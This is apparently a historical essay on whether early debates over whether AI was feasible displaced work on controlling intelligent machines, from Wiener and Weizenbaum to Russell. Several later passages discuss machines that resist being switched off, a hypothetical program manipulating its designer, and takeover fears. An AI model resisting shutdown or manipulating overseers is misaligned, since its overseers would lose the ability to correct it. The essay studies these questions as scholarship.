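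Weizenbaum's objection to computer psychotherapy does not depend on that premise. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with such therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He wrote that a surgeon has to treat a patient as an object while cutting but should still remember that the patient is a person, and that nobody should ever lead the patient to see himself as a mere object. He feared that therapy by machine would do that, and that the resulting image of humanity would ruin human culture.

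Weizenbaum would have had the same objection to a program that was brilliant at therapy. Gregory had taken a similar view of machine judges. But Weizenbaum also predicted how patients would come to see themselves, and ELIZA is weak evidence for that prediction. Its users overestimated the machine by treating it as a companion, which is different from thinking less of themselves.

These objections are separate from the control question as Wiener had put it. Wiener feared a machine that pursues the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it. Weizenbaum would still have opposed a therapy program that did exactly what its designers wanted, with a nurse standing by to switch it off. Wiener's bottle factory does nothing that only a human ought to attempt, but it still bankrupts its owner. Weizenbaum also wanted to keep some of the hardest intellectual work from any machine, even the docile kind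 to which Good had hoped to hand it.

Weizenbaum also used the word "control" differently from Wiener, who worried that people would have too little control over their machines. In an article on compulsive programmers, Weizenbaum (1975) described people who wanted too much. He connected their behavior with fantasies of omnipotence, which need constant proof, and wrote that "the test of power is control".

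### Programs that nobody understands

The two concerns overlap most in the book's ninth chapter, whose main point, according to Buchanan, is that computer programs are hard to understand, often so complex that nobody knows the basis for their decisions. Weizenbaum argued that managers, physicians and other decision makers therefore do not feel responsible for the consequences. He compared them to doctors who had become "mere conduits" between their patients and the drug companies.

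The dangers Michie's group listed in 1972 included losing control of complex systems because people could not understand them. Weizenbaum was more interested in who is responsible for the result. Suppose a hospital sends a patient home on a program's advice and the patient dies. If nobody can reconstruct why the program gave that advice, nobody can correct the program before the next case, which is a failure of control. The doctor can also say the decision was not his, even if the program was right on average and needed no correction.

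### Research that ought to stop

By Buchanan's account, Weizenbaum asked his colleagues to renounce three kinds of project: those that "represent an attack on life itself", those that put a computer in place of "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and those with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. RAND, which had published Dreyfus, also published a review of Weizenbaum's book, *A Computer and Its Man*. The review describes the book's purpose as showing that computers ought not to do certain things and that people ought not to do certain kinds of research.

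One of Weizenbaum's examples came from the Vietnam War. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, recounts his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not think a moral objection was enough. They proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Weizenbaum's point was that experts who argue only about means can end up supplying a new weapon.

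He applied the same test to automatic speech recognition, which the Defense Department was funding. He wrote that the main sponsor saw the project as a long step toward "a fully automated battlefield", and he thought governments would use the technology for snooping. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency intercepted virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and used computers to sort it. He inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because no machine could yet understand them. Weizenbaum worried about what would happen if speech recognition succeeded, whereas Lighthill had called the money spent on it wasted because he thought the work would fail.

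On this point he seems to have gone further toward control than anyone at Villa Serbelloni, since the surest way to keep a dangerous machine under control is not to build it. But his rule about side effects is much too broad. As Buchanan objected, almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century, such as work on energy or transportation, would have side effects nobody could foresee.

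### McCarthy's review

McCarthy's review, "An Unreasonable Book", listed five main points in Weizenbaum's book, and Weizenbaum answered each in April 1976. The first, as McCarthy read it, was that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum replied with his sentence about seeing no bound. McCarthy had also accused him of holding that researchers should give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years, to which Weizenbaum replied with his warning against arguing from present ignorance.

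Both misreadings attribute to Weizenbaum something close to what Dreyfus or Lighthill had argued. They are the best evidence in this episode that the long fight over feasibility affected how researchers understood a different question. But McCarthy did not invent the theme. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had worked with Buchanan on the chemistry program Dendral, also thought the book predicted that no computer would ever match human creative imagination to any significant degree. Some confusion was to be expected, because Weizenbaum said both that machine intelligence has no known bound and that it will never reach some human abilities.

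McCarthy did see that Weizenbaum thought there were tasks nobody should program computers to do. He replied that if a task is bad in itself, people should not do it either, and if it is worth doing, as psychotherapy sometimes is, then what matters is whether the machine does it well. This is a serious reply because it requires Weizenbaum to name a harm that remains when the treatment works, and the only one he named was speculative damage to patients' view of themselves.

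McCarthy also defended the freedom of research. Weizenbaum had written that people with a firm sense of their own identity have no need to ask how to act. McCarthy found this "menacing" because he thought applying it to any particular case would require a priesthood. Weizenbaum replied that he had meant the opposite, that people need no experts to tell them what is right. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but McCarthy's worry remains. If people's consciences disagree about a research project, somebody has to decide whether it goes ahead, and appealing to self-knowledge does not help that person decide.

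McCarthy repeatedly attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics, and warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum compared the first charge to calling someone a "commie" and called the second "bizarre and absurd". He said the book's main point, if it had just one, was that no single way of seeing the world is sufficient, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics, and concluded that it was "no wonder we talk past one another".

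In a later review, McCarthy acknowledged that Weizenbaum's argument was moral and that it set no explicit limit on what problems computers might solve, except where they have to understand people. He still disliked the argument, objecting that Weizenbaum would forbid certain hypotheses and experiments because they were "obscene", whether or not they were dangerous. By then he plainly understood the question, and he was defending the right to do the research.

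### Reviewers who took up the question

Buchanan addressed the question of what computers ought to do more fully than any other reviewer. He doubted that the rule about whole persons was as simple as it looked, because people sometimes want to be anonymous, as when they vote. He also thought that a program's danger depends on who uses it. A competent manager, by his standard, understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override the program. A program becomes less dangerous, whoever uses it, if it can show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions.

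Buchanan connected these proposals about control with Wiener, who he said had raised the same concerns in "less inflamatory books". In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wanted people and computers each to be given the tasks that properly belong to them. Buchanan preferred this to renunciation because it left researchers something to work on, such as how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output. But he had already admitted that programs are not easily understood. Until somebody solved that problem, few managers would be competent by his definition, and he did not suggest that the others stop using the programs in the meantime.

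Buchanan also defended research, because he thought scientists could learn the limits of computers only by working on programs near those limits. He was most distressed by a passage about recombinant DNA research, in which Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to stop. Buchanan replied that if scientists gave no reasons, the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions. This is the best criticism anyone made of the book, because it applies even to someone who shares all of Weizenbaum's fears.

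Lederberg agreed that people must keep responsibility for moral decisions. He was most persuaded by Weizenbaum's point that compassion and judgment require a lifetime of being human and of having shared love. But he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous. Machines that understood speech might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but they might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. He warned that talk of the unknowable can hold back useful work, as he believed it had delayed the understanding of DNA.

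Lederberg also made a point about control that none of the others matched. He expected that some hard problems could be solved only by programs that grow from a starting program, without a person writing every detail. People might then solve problems without understanding how. He wrote that they should not trust such a program merely because they thought its original design was clever, and should treat it as an experiment "to be validated only by experience". That is sound advice for a program that recommends treatments or plays chess, but not for Wiener's war machine, because testing it by experience would be too dangerous.

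Two other reviewers had less to say about particular uses of computers. Benjamin Kuipers, whose reactions appeared alongside McCarthy's in the SIGART newsletter, granted that the book mentioned important concerns, but thought that personal attacks obscured them. He recommended an article in *Harper's* called "In Praise of Technology" for another view of technology in modern society. Michie, who had written the warning about cities in *Nature*, defended science in general. According to Powell, he objected mainly because he believed in science as the way forward. Powell quotes his prediction that scientists who shared this belief would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy".

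### How much of the hostility was about tone

Even the friendlier reviewers complained about how Weizenbaum treated his colleagues. Buchanan mentioned "backbiting", and Lederberg described him bludgeoning people with twenty-year-old quotations. Weizenbaum had called the field's leaders the "artificial intelligentsia". Weizenbaum (1975) had already cited Simon as an explicit example of how science "deliberately and consciously plans to distort reality". He was no gentler in his reply to McCarthy, asking whether McCarthy had "a logical calculus" that proved wrong any idea the new left held.

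Anger affected which arguments Weizenbaum answered. In September 1976 Buchanan was preparing to issue the Stanford reviews together and invited him to comment. Weizenbaum (1976) replied that Buchanan's review was not offensive, "to say the very least", so he did not feel compelled by anger to respond. He thought it deserved a careful answer but said he would not find the time to write one. He had written five pages in response to McCarthy's accusations, yet he left Buchanan's more thoughtful objections unanswered. In this case a quarrel about manners did more than one about feasibility to push the better question aside.

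A politer tone would not have won the field over, however. Buchanan and Lederberg both separated their complaints about tone from their objections to limits on research, and they would presumably have objected to the limits anyway. People whose work was not at stake could be much warmer. *Book-review complaint* (Greenberger, 1977), a letter to *Physics Today*, reported a rave review in The New York Review of Books and recommendations from the linguist Noam Chomsky and Lewis Mumford, a historian and critic of technology. It protested that *Physics Today*'s choice of McCarthy as reviewer was "letting the wolf tend the sheep".

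### Was he a lone heretic?

The historian Zachary Loeb has used Weizenbaum's correspondence with Mumford to show that he belonged to a wider group of critics of technology, even if he was lonely among computer scientists. Historians have often portrayed him as one dissenter against a united profession, but Powell disputes that the profession never asked about its effects on society. Minsky and Simon had both contributed to a 1964 volume on computers and the future of the world. Powell also finds that Weizenbaum and the group at Lake Como shared several worries, including programs that nobody understands, unintended side effects and damage to people's image of themselves.

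Powell is right about the worries, but the proposed responses differed greatly. In the 1972 article that Michie assigned to the group, Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on computers and society relied on computer scientists to protect everyone from harm, and he called for "human answers" to human questions. Michie's group mostly proposed more research. Weizenbaum thought that researchers should sometimes decline to build a system, and very few of his colleagues agreed.

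## Did the dispute over feasibility cause the neglect of control?

Most of Weizenbaum's critics saw that he was asking what computers ought to do, and they rejected his answer. After ten years of argument with Dreyfus and Lighthill, they could still discuss questions other than feasibility. The field's leading figures had also mentioned losing control of machines more often than their reputation suggests. Good, Minsky, McCarthy and Michie had each described a way it could happen. But none of them turned the subject into a line of research, with students, grants and results that other people could build on, as they had done with chess and theorem proving. The displacement claim is meant to explain that neglect, and it has three versions that differ in strength.

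According to the causal version, some of the founders would have worked on control if nobody had attacked their field. According to the weaker postponement version, they may have had other reasons for leaving control alone, but the dispute gave them a respectable reason to put it off. They could say it was too early to worry about success when they still had to prove that the field could succeed. According to the coincidence version, they would have neglected control just as much if everyone had agreed from the start that intelligent machines were possible.

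We can't observe how researchers would have treated control in the 1960s without Dreyfus. But if the dispute over feasibility caused them to neglect it, they should have given it more attention before the attacks on their field than after, and the people and countries under the heaviest attack should have given it the least.

### How the argument could have crowded out control

The simplest possibility is that the critics chose the subject and the defenders had to follow. Papert wrote a long memo about Dreyfus when he would rather have written about how people should think about machines. McCarthy was still arguing with Lighthill years after their debate. In *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, his review of a book on AI by philosophers and social scientists, he recalled an exchange with Lighthill that was entirely about how long a science may take. McCarthy had asked why AI researchers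 should give up after 20 years when physicists had not mastered turbulence in 100, and Lighthill answered that the physicists should give up on turbulence.

Yet McCarthy welcomed this kind of argument. In the same review he invited doubters to devise the easiest task that they thought computers could not do. He discussed an example from the sociologist Harry Collins, in which a cricket team accidentally had an extra man on the field, nobody noticed until much later, and the rule book did not tell the referee what to do. McCarthy wrote that AI had to treat such examples as challenges, and he suggested some ideas from logic that might help. A critic who doubts that a program could referee cricket gives programmers a problem to work on, which Wiener's story about a bottle factory did not do. If researchers liked arguing about feasibility because it suggested programs to write, the critics did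 not force the subject on them.

Failed predictions may have discouraged talk of superhuman machines. In 1974 McCarthy asked his colleagues to be more guarded in their forecasts, which he wrote would be "a great relief to the rest of the workers in AI". Anyone who warned about superhuman machines had to suggest that they might be coming, and so risked sounding like the letter-writers whose "wild predictions" Lighthill had mocked.

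AI researchers kept making forecasts in public, though embarrassment over past ones could have silenced the more cautious among them. In August 1973, four months after the Science Research Council (SRC) published Lighthill's report, researchers presented an optimistic survey of future applications at an international AI conference at Stanford. According to Powell, Michie recommended this survey as reading for the course he proposed at Edinburgh. Embarrassment therefore does not explain why researchers who forecast the benefits of advanced machines said so little about the dangers.

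Researchers also had to show their sponsors something useful. *Animo nullius* (Penn 2023) reports that Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, later said that Newell, Simon and Shaw's theorem-proving program had solved "the demo to sponsor problem". A study of how machines might go wrong makes a poor demonstration. In Britain, Lighthill's report increased the pressure to be practical. In one of the letters Agar found, from December 1973, the writer cited a planned American "crawler" for Mars to defend the kind of robot research Lighthill had condemned.

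But sponsors wanted results before Dreyfus wrote, and would have wanted them even if he hadn't. Control was also not an obviously hopeless subject for a grant. McCarthy credited much of AI's military funding to Licklider, who had argued around 1960 that the armed forces were building large command and control systems with no support for the relevant basic science. Here "control" means commanders directing their own forces, but Wiener's war machine was a system of this kind. A researcher could have told the Defense Department that it needed to know whether such a system might pursue the wrong goal too fast for an officer to stop it. Neither Penn nor Powell gives an example of anyone making that argument.

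People on both sides of the dispute also had no pressing reason to discuss controlling intelligent machines, because they thought such machines were either impossible or distant. This is the most convincing of the mechanisms because it explains the silence of both critics and defenders without assuming that anyone was afraid or dishonest. However, it depends on what people believed about feasibility, whether or not they were arguing about it. Even without Dreyfus's criticism, McCarthy could have decided that fundamental discoveries were missing and that control could therefore wait.

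The dispute might still have contributed to the neglect by making defenders more cautious about dates. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, whereas in 1973 McCarthy wrote that human-level intelligence "may take a long time". But McCarthy had never made Simon's prediction, so the contrast is weak evidence that criticism changed anyone's mind.

### Would a warning have helped the defenders?

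There is a good argument that the dispute should have drawn more attention to control. Warning that people may lose control of intelligent machines implies that such machines are possible, and this would have been useful to researchers accused of pursuing something impossible. They could have said that the machines were coming, that they might be dangerous, and that the country needed experts who understood them.

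The public would have recognized the danger, so AI researchers would only have had to say that it deserved study. Hong describes a decade full of such fears. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a scientist builds an intelligent computer that takes over the world. In 1964, Lewis Mumford wrote of a system of technology that was escaping even its own "technical and managerial elites". A comic poem of 1961 had thinking machines "outwitting their masters".

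Michie came close to using a warning to seek funding in 1973, when he described cities that nobody could control and asked for £4,000 to continue the study. He does not seem to have got the money. A warning helps a field only if its funders believe the danger is real, and Lighthill had treated talk of superhuman machines as a sign of bad judgment. A funder who did believe the warning might also decide to stop the research, which is roughly what Weizenbaum wanted for some projects. A prudent defender of the field could therefore have chosen either to warn of the danger or to stay silent. Silence may have been a tactic in particular cases, but a historian cannot infer that motive from the silence.

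### Before Dreyfus wrote

The timing fits poorly with the claim that the dispute over feasibility caused the neglect of control. Between 1956 and 1964 the founders of AI did no more work on control than they did afterwards, although Wiener raised the question in *Science* and Samuel answered him there.

Some of the neglect goes back to the naming of the field. In *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, so that he would not have to either accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. His stated objection was that cybernetics concentrated too much on analogue feedback, and he was not trying to avoid Wiener's warnings. But separating the field from cybernetics also separated it from the scientist who worried most about control. Minsky told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced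 him either, because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas.

The founders had not learned about the question from Turing either. At a panel on the history of the field in about 1979, McCarthy asked who had read Turing's 1950 paper early in their work on AI, and nobody said yes. He thought the paper became well known only after a popular anthology reprinted it in 1956. These memories were recounted decades later and cover only the people on one panel, but they suggest that several founders began their research without having read either of the people who had thought about where it might lead.

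*Inventing Intelligence*, Penn's 2020 thesis on Simon, McCarthy, Minsky and the neural-network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt, argues that Minsky's 1961 paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" set an initial research agenda for the next two decades. If so, Dreyfus entered the debate four years too late to push control off the agenda, though he could have helped to keep it off.

Penn makes his own displacement claim, which does not depend on critics. He argues that by the late 1950s the founders' speculative rhetoric and loose definitions had drawn attention to how they might achieve their aims and "away from whether they were well founded". On this account, the founders were already overlooking the question of feasibility. People too busy working out how to carry out a project to ask whether it can work are also unlikely to ask whether they could control the result.

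A defender of the causal version can reply that doubts about feasibility began before 1965. Mortimer Taube, who had directed research divisions at the Library of Congress, attacked "the myth of thinking machines" in a 1961 book. He compared AI to astrology four years before Dreyfus compared it to alchemy, and accused the field of wasting money and being socially irresponsible.

The founders had met such doubts earlier, when they applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for money for the Dartmouth meeting. Warren Weaver, who ran the foundation's natural sciences division, wrote privately in 1955 that he was "very doubtful" the foundation should act on the request. His colleague Robert Morison thought mathematical theories of the brain were still "pre-Newtonian" and urged the organizers to include psychologists, to keep the group from "speculating too wildly". Morison approved $7,500 of the $13,500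 they wanted, calling it a "modest gamble". In the passages that Penn quotes, the two officials worried about whether the research was sound, and neither asked what would happen if it succeeded.

This reply resolves the problem with the dates, but it changes the causal claim. The cause is now the ordinary doubt that a new science meets when it seeks funding, rather than the dispute with Dreyfus and Lighthill. Most new sciences meet such doubt, whether or not they are dangerous.

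The years after 1965 also fit poorly with the claim that the dispute caused the neglect. The founders and their colleagues said more about control while the dispute was at its height than they had before it began. Minsky wrote about the "governor" in 1968, Gregory published his essay in 1971, the group met at Villa Serbelloni in 1972, and Michie's warning appeared in *Nature* in 1973. Four items are too few to establish a trend, and a growing field will produce more writing on almost everything, but the dispute did not stop people from raising the subject.

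### Who came under attack and who spoke

Michie had more to lose from Lighthill's report than any other researcher, yet he did the most to keep the question of control alive. Powell concludes that Michie, known as a staunch defender of the field, deserves recognition for this too. The men at Villa Serbelloni who worked for Xerox and IBM had little to fear from Lighthill or Dreyfus, and by Michie's account they lost interest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the dispute over feasibility had caused the neglect of control.

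Criticism may even have pushed Michie toward the subject. Powell cites Agar's view that the Lighthill report compelled him to reflect on how far his science should respond to practical problems. A researcher who has to explain the purpose of his work may well start to think about its effects. But Michie had begun planning the conference before anyone approached Lighthill, so the report cannot have been the source of his interest.

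Papert's case points the other way, because he wrote the longest answer to Dreyfus and said almost nothing about control. Simon, whom Dreyfus attacked most persistently, had shown some interest in the social effects of computers before Dreyfus singled him out, contributing to a 1964 book on the subject. It is unknown whether the attacks reduced that interest. With so few people, differences in temperament could explain the whole pattern. Michie was a lifelong socialist who thought scientists had duties to society, and McCarthy was an optimist who distrusted anyone who wanted to restrict research.

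The dispute may have affected only where researchers voiced concerns about control. Michie did not mention danger in his printed reply to Lighthill but warned of it in *Nature*. If other researchers made similar choices, historians who rely on their published replies to critics will overestimate how much they neglected control.

### Britain and the better-funded American laboratories

If fear of losing grants kept researchers from studying how to control machines, those with secure funding should have been freer to study it. The leading American laboratories had far more secure funding than the British ones. Penn cites an estimate that the AI group at MIT had an annual budget in the millions of dollars less than a decade after the Dartmouth meeting. He also quotes the historian Yarden Katz's finding that MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute received over 70 per cent of the AI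 funding from the Defense Department's research agency between 1970 and 1980.

McCarthy explained in his review that this money came from a new agency that barely consulted the scientific establishment, while European AI had to live on "crumbs" left by older sciences. When Europeans were arguing about whether to found a new AI society, the British researcher Pat Hayes wrote that "the entire European AI production" was "smaller than Stanford's".

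The rich American laboratories did not use their freedom to study control. A British researcher organized the 1972 meeting, and most of the Americans who attended let the subject drop. This is good evidence against the idea that British-style pressure on grants caused the neglect. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the dispute as a whole, because Dreyfus was an American who had worked at the same university as Minsky and Papert. American researchers also came under pressure to show military relevance after the Mansfield Amendment. They were better off than the British, but their funding and reputation could still be challenged.

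The comparison also depends on how badly British researchers suffered. In *The Early Days of the AISB*, a short history of Britain's AI society, Alonso (2024) calls the "AI winter" that followed Lighthill's report "rather mild". In 1972, an SRC panel had recommended at least one more major center for machine intelligence. The SRC set up a standing panel on AI in 1974 and kept awarding grants to Edinburgh staff, including Michie. Edinburgh and Sussex began teaching the subject in 1974–75. The society held its first conference in 1974, and its membership grew steadily. Its members were also in good enough spirits to publish a parody, "The Darkvale Report on Applied Mathematics", in July 1973.

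Alonso, an AI researcher and former vice-chair of the society, describes himself as "by no means a professional historian". New panels and courses also do not replace a robotics project that lost its funding, and Michie and others at Edinburgh remembered the period as a disaster. But if Alonso is even partly right, British researchers still had enough support to do some work on control after 1973, and the cuts explain less of the neglect than they seem to.

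British researchers may already have been neglecting the question of control years before Lighthill threatened their grants, even though Good, who had raised it, helped to run their society. He and Michie both sat on its five-man steering committee when it began in 1964. The following year, Good published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine, which he thought might be the last invention people would ever need to make. Alonso mentions specialist meetings on chess, theorem proving and robotics, but none on ultraintelligent machines, though his history is brief and may have left one out.

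### The reasons people gave

Another way to test the claim is to look for people who raised the question of control and then put it aside, and ask why. If the dispute displaced the question, their reasons should come from the dispute.

Dreyfus set aside the question of control because of the dispute over feasibility. In 1972 he quoted Minsky on machines that might be hard to restrain, then turned to the failure of Simon's predictions. Papert gave up another essay to write his memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, but that essay does not seem to have been about control, so the memo is only a partial example of displacement. Samuel put the question aside in 1960 because he believed that machines have no will. McCarthy did so in the 1970s because he thought nobody could design controls for a machine before understanding how it would work. Neither reason depended on a critic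 of AI. The clearest case of displacement therefore comes from the field's chief critic, although the claim is about its founders.

McCarthy provided a later example in *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. The book he was reviewing quoted a writer named Athanasiou, who said of AI scientists that "the old myths of tragic hubris don't trouble them at all". McCarthy replied that it was hard to get down to discussing the combinatorial explosion "after such bombast". Faced with a charge that his colleagues did not worry about the consequences of their work, he wished to return to a technical problem. Athanasiou's passage was bombastic and contained no argument to examine. But McCarthy's reply suggests one way the subject disappeared from technical writing. It reached researchers as an insult from outsiders, which they had no obligation to answer.

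This kind of test can identify only people who began to discuss control, because those who never thought of it, or who thought of it and decided not to write about it, left nothing to quote.

### Other explanations

The machines of the time were weak. McCarthy considered existing self-improving programs too primitive to be dangerous, and he was right. This weakness is a good explanation for why few people studied the control of superhuman machines, but Wiener's warning did not require superhuman machines. The United States had 5,400 electronic computers in 1960 and 75,000 in 1970, according to figures Penn cites. Michie's group saw that people could lose control of ordinary systems like these as they connected them, so there was already a control problem to study.

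Confidence in the benefits of computing also came before the dispute. In the mid-1950s McCarthy represented Dartmouth at an IBM-funded computing center at MIT. His job included persuading other academics to use computers, and 40 per cent of his students were professors. Someone who spends his early career promoting a technology is likely to notice its uses before its dangers. This may help explain why McCarthy neglected the question of control, but enthusiasm did not stop Good, who wanted the ultraintelligent machine as much as anyone, from describing how it might go wrong.

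Samuel's belief that programs do only what people tell them explains his own lack of concern, but not the whole field's. Minsky expected that people might struggle to restrain self-improving machines, and McCarthy imagined a program that manipulated its designer, so neither can have found Samuel's argument fully reassuring.

Another explanation for the neglect, that researchers had nothing technical to work on, is harder to dismiss. A researcher who fully accepted Wiener's article in 1960 would still have had no equations to solve and no program to write. McCarthy did not see his work on logic and common sense as neglecting control, because he thought a better theory of intelligence had to come first. This explanation does not depend on critics. It is weaker for the years after 1972, when Michie listed projects that people could have started immediately, such as auditing procedures.

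All four explanations would have applied even if Dreyfus had never written about AI, which favors the view that the dispute and the neglect of control merely coincided. But the explanations do not rule out the other views. A researcher could have thought machines too weak to worry about and also welcomed an excuse not to discuss controlling them.

### What the archives could show

McCarthy complained that historians of AI made too little use of old grant proposals, referees' reports and the memoranda in which funding agencies justified their decisions. He pointed out that these documents often record what a researcher hoped to achieve in ways that published articles do not. They are also the best place to look for evidence about control, since most of the founders have died.

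To support the causal version, a historian would need to find someone who planned to work on control but gave it up because of the dispute. Michie's papers at the British Library include his 1973 proposal for a two-year study and his letters to Balfour about the meetings that never took place. If a colleague refused to join because talk of machines taking over would embarrass the field after Lighthill, that would be direct evidence. If colleagues cited only busy schedules and lack of interest, the causal version would lose its most promising case. The Rockefeller Foundation's file on the 1972 conference might also show why Michie removed the word "responsibility" from the title.

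If the postponement version is right, researchers should have told different audiences different things. If a laboratory promised the Defense Department impressive machines within ten years while its director told people who asked about control that it was too early to say anything useful, that would suggest "too early" was an excuse. If he gave both audiences the same long and uncertain timetable, he probably meant it. McCarthy recommended using the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the government's side of such exchanges, and his own papers are at Stanford.

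Lighthill's papers, at University College London, contain notes on the replies he received while preparing his survey. The notes may identify the scientists whose forecasts of superhuman machines he quoted. If those scientists' letters also contain warnings that he left out, then at least once a critic removed the question of control from the public argument.

The explanation that the dispute and the neglect merely coincided is the hardest to confirm, because people seldom write down that they have not thought about something. The best evidence for it would come from proposals, diaries and letters written before 1965. If the founders discussed in private what their machines might do but never mentioned controlling them, the later dispute would have displaced little concern about control.

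## Does arguing over what machines can do still crowd out the question of control?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle brought a new question into the feasibility debate, whether following a program is enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese symbols. People outside pass in written questions, the man follows the rules and passes back answers, and the people take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that following a program cannot be enough, because the man does so and understands nothing. Critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole arrangement of man, book and room.

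Dreyfus argued that digital computers could not do certain things. Searle was willing to suppose they might do all of them, and asked whether they would understand what they were doing. His argument has very little bearing on control. If the Chinese room in his thought experiment sent instructions to a power station, a wrong instruction could cause a blackout whether or not anything in the room understood it.

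### Control as a research subject

AI researchers were slower to take up the question of control. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls wondering how AI's leading figures would answer the question "What if you succeed?" He thought they had given it little or no consideration. He and Peter Norvig raised it at the end of their 1995 textbook, where they mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but he writes that most of them were outside the field.

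A few insiders had started earlier. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop a software agent from doing damage, such as destroying files, while carrying out an order. This was Wiener's problem on the scale of one computer. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), assembled a group to study the field's long-term possibilities and nearer concerns. It met for three days at Asilomar in California. Michie never managed to hold a second conference after Lake Como, but the Asilomar meeting led to a permanent project at Stanford, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in 2016.

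*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the question of control to a wide public, and Russell founded a center at Berkeley to work on it. Research on control now had the students, grants and results it had lacked in the 1970s.

One of those results concerns the off switch. In what Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Such a machine has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even without a built-in drive to survive, because it cannot reach its objective once it is off. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine calculates that a plan has a 70 per cent chance of having a value of 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of having a value of −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 7 − 3, or 4, and switching itself off has a value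 of 0. If the machine lets the owner decide, and she knows which case is true, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, for an expected value of 7. The machine therefore does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

The argument fails if the owner judges badly, or if the machine becomes certain too soon. But researchers can study both problems with equations and experiments, and readers who accepted Wiener's warning in 1960 had nothing comparable to work on.

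### Did AI researchers start denying that AI was possible?

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019), Russell accused some colleagues of changing their position. He wrote that they were now claiming superhuman AI was impossible, which to his knowledge no serious AI researcher had said in public before. He compared them to cancer biologists who announce that they have always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, because people in the field felt that anyone who raised the risk was attacking AI.

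If he is right, arguing over whether machines can think still displaces questions about control, but the argument has reversed. In the 1960s researchers defended their field by insisting that intelligent machines were possible, but fifty years later some of them defended it against worries about control by denying this.

Russell's main evidence is one sentence in the Stanford report, which states that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The seventeen-member panel, which included Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, gave no argument for this claim about feasibility. It used the claim to answer a fear, since the same paragraph opens by calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional.

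However, the sentence is weaker than Russell made it sound. It includes the word "probably", and it does not deny that machines could reach human level, although he said it did. The panel was more careful in the executive summary, where it wrote only that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat. It also warned that fear and suspicion could impede work on making AI safe and reliable. Russell did not name anyone on the panel who had previously defended the possibility of superhuman machines, so he did not show that anyone had changed sides.

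Most of the other people Russell quotes did not say that such machines were impossible. Andrew Ng compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which is a claim about how far off they were. Yann LeCun and Brooks made claims about control. LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in, which is close to what Samuel told Wiener in 1960. Russell replied, much as Wiener's defenders could have then, that a machine will try to preserve itself as a step toward almost any goal, whether or not it has instincts. Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replied that a machine may well know that it is causing problems and still have no reason to avoid them if its objective leaves them out.

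A 2016 survey by Etzioni supports Russell better than his own quotations do. Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of AAAI when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 answered. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose "never". So about 20 established researchers denied that superintelligence would ever come. But nobody had asked them before the subject became controversial, so the survey cannot show that they had changed their minds. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* also lists prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, and argues that leaders of the field had helped to raise it from the beginning. Russell had identified a group within the field, perhaps a new one, but the field as a whole had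 not reversed its position.

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented his survey as evidence that few experts thought AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had never asked the experts about a threat. Bostrom had asked the most cited AI researchers about it, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would turn out badly for humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Etzioni replied that claims about the risk should rest on data.

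This substitutes a claim about feasibility for an answer about control more clearly than anything AI's founders left behind. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) takes the opposite position. It predicts that human-level machines will arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argues that research on control should begin anyway because, by its estimate, the work will take several decades.

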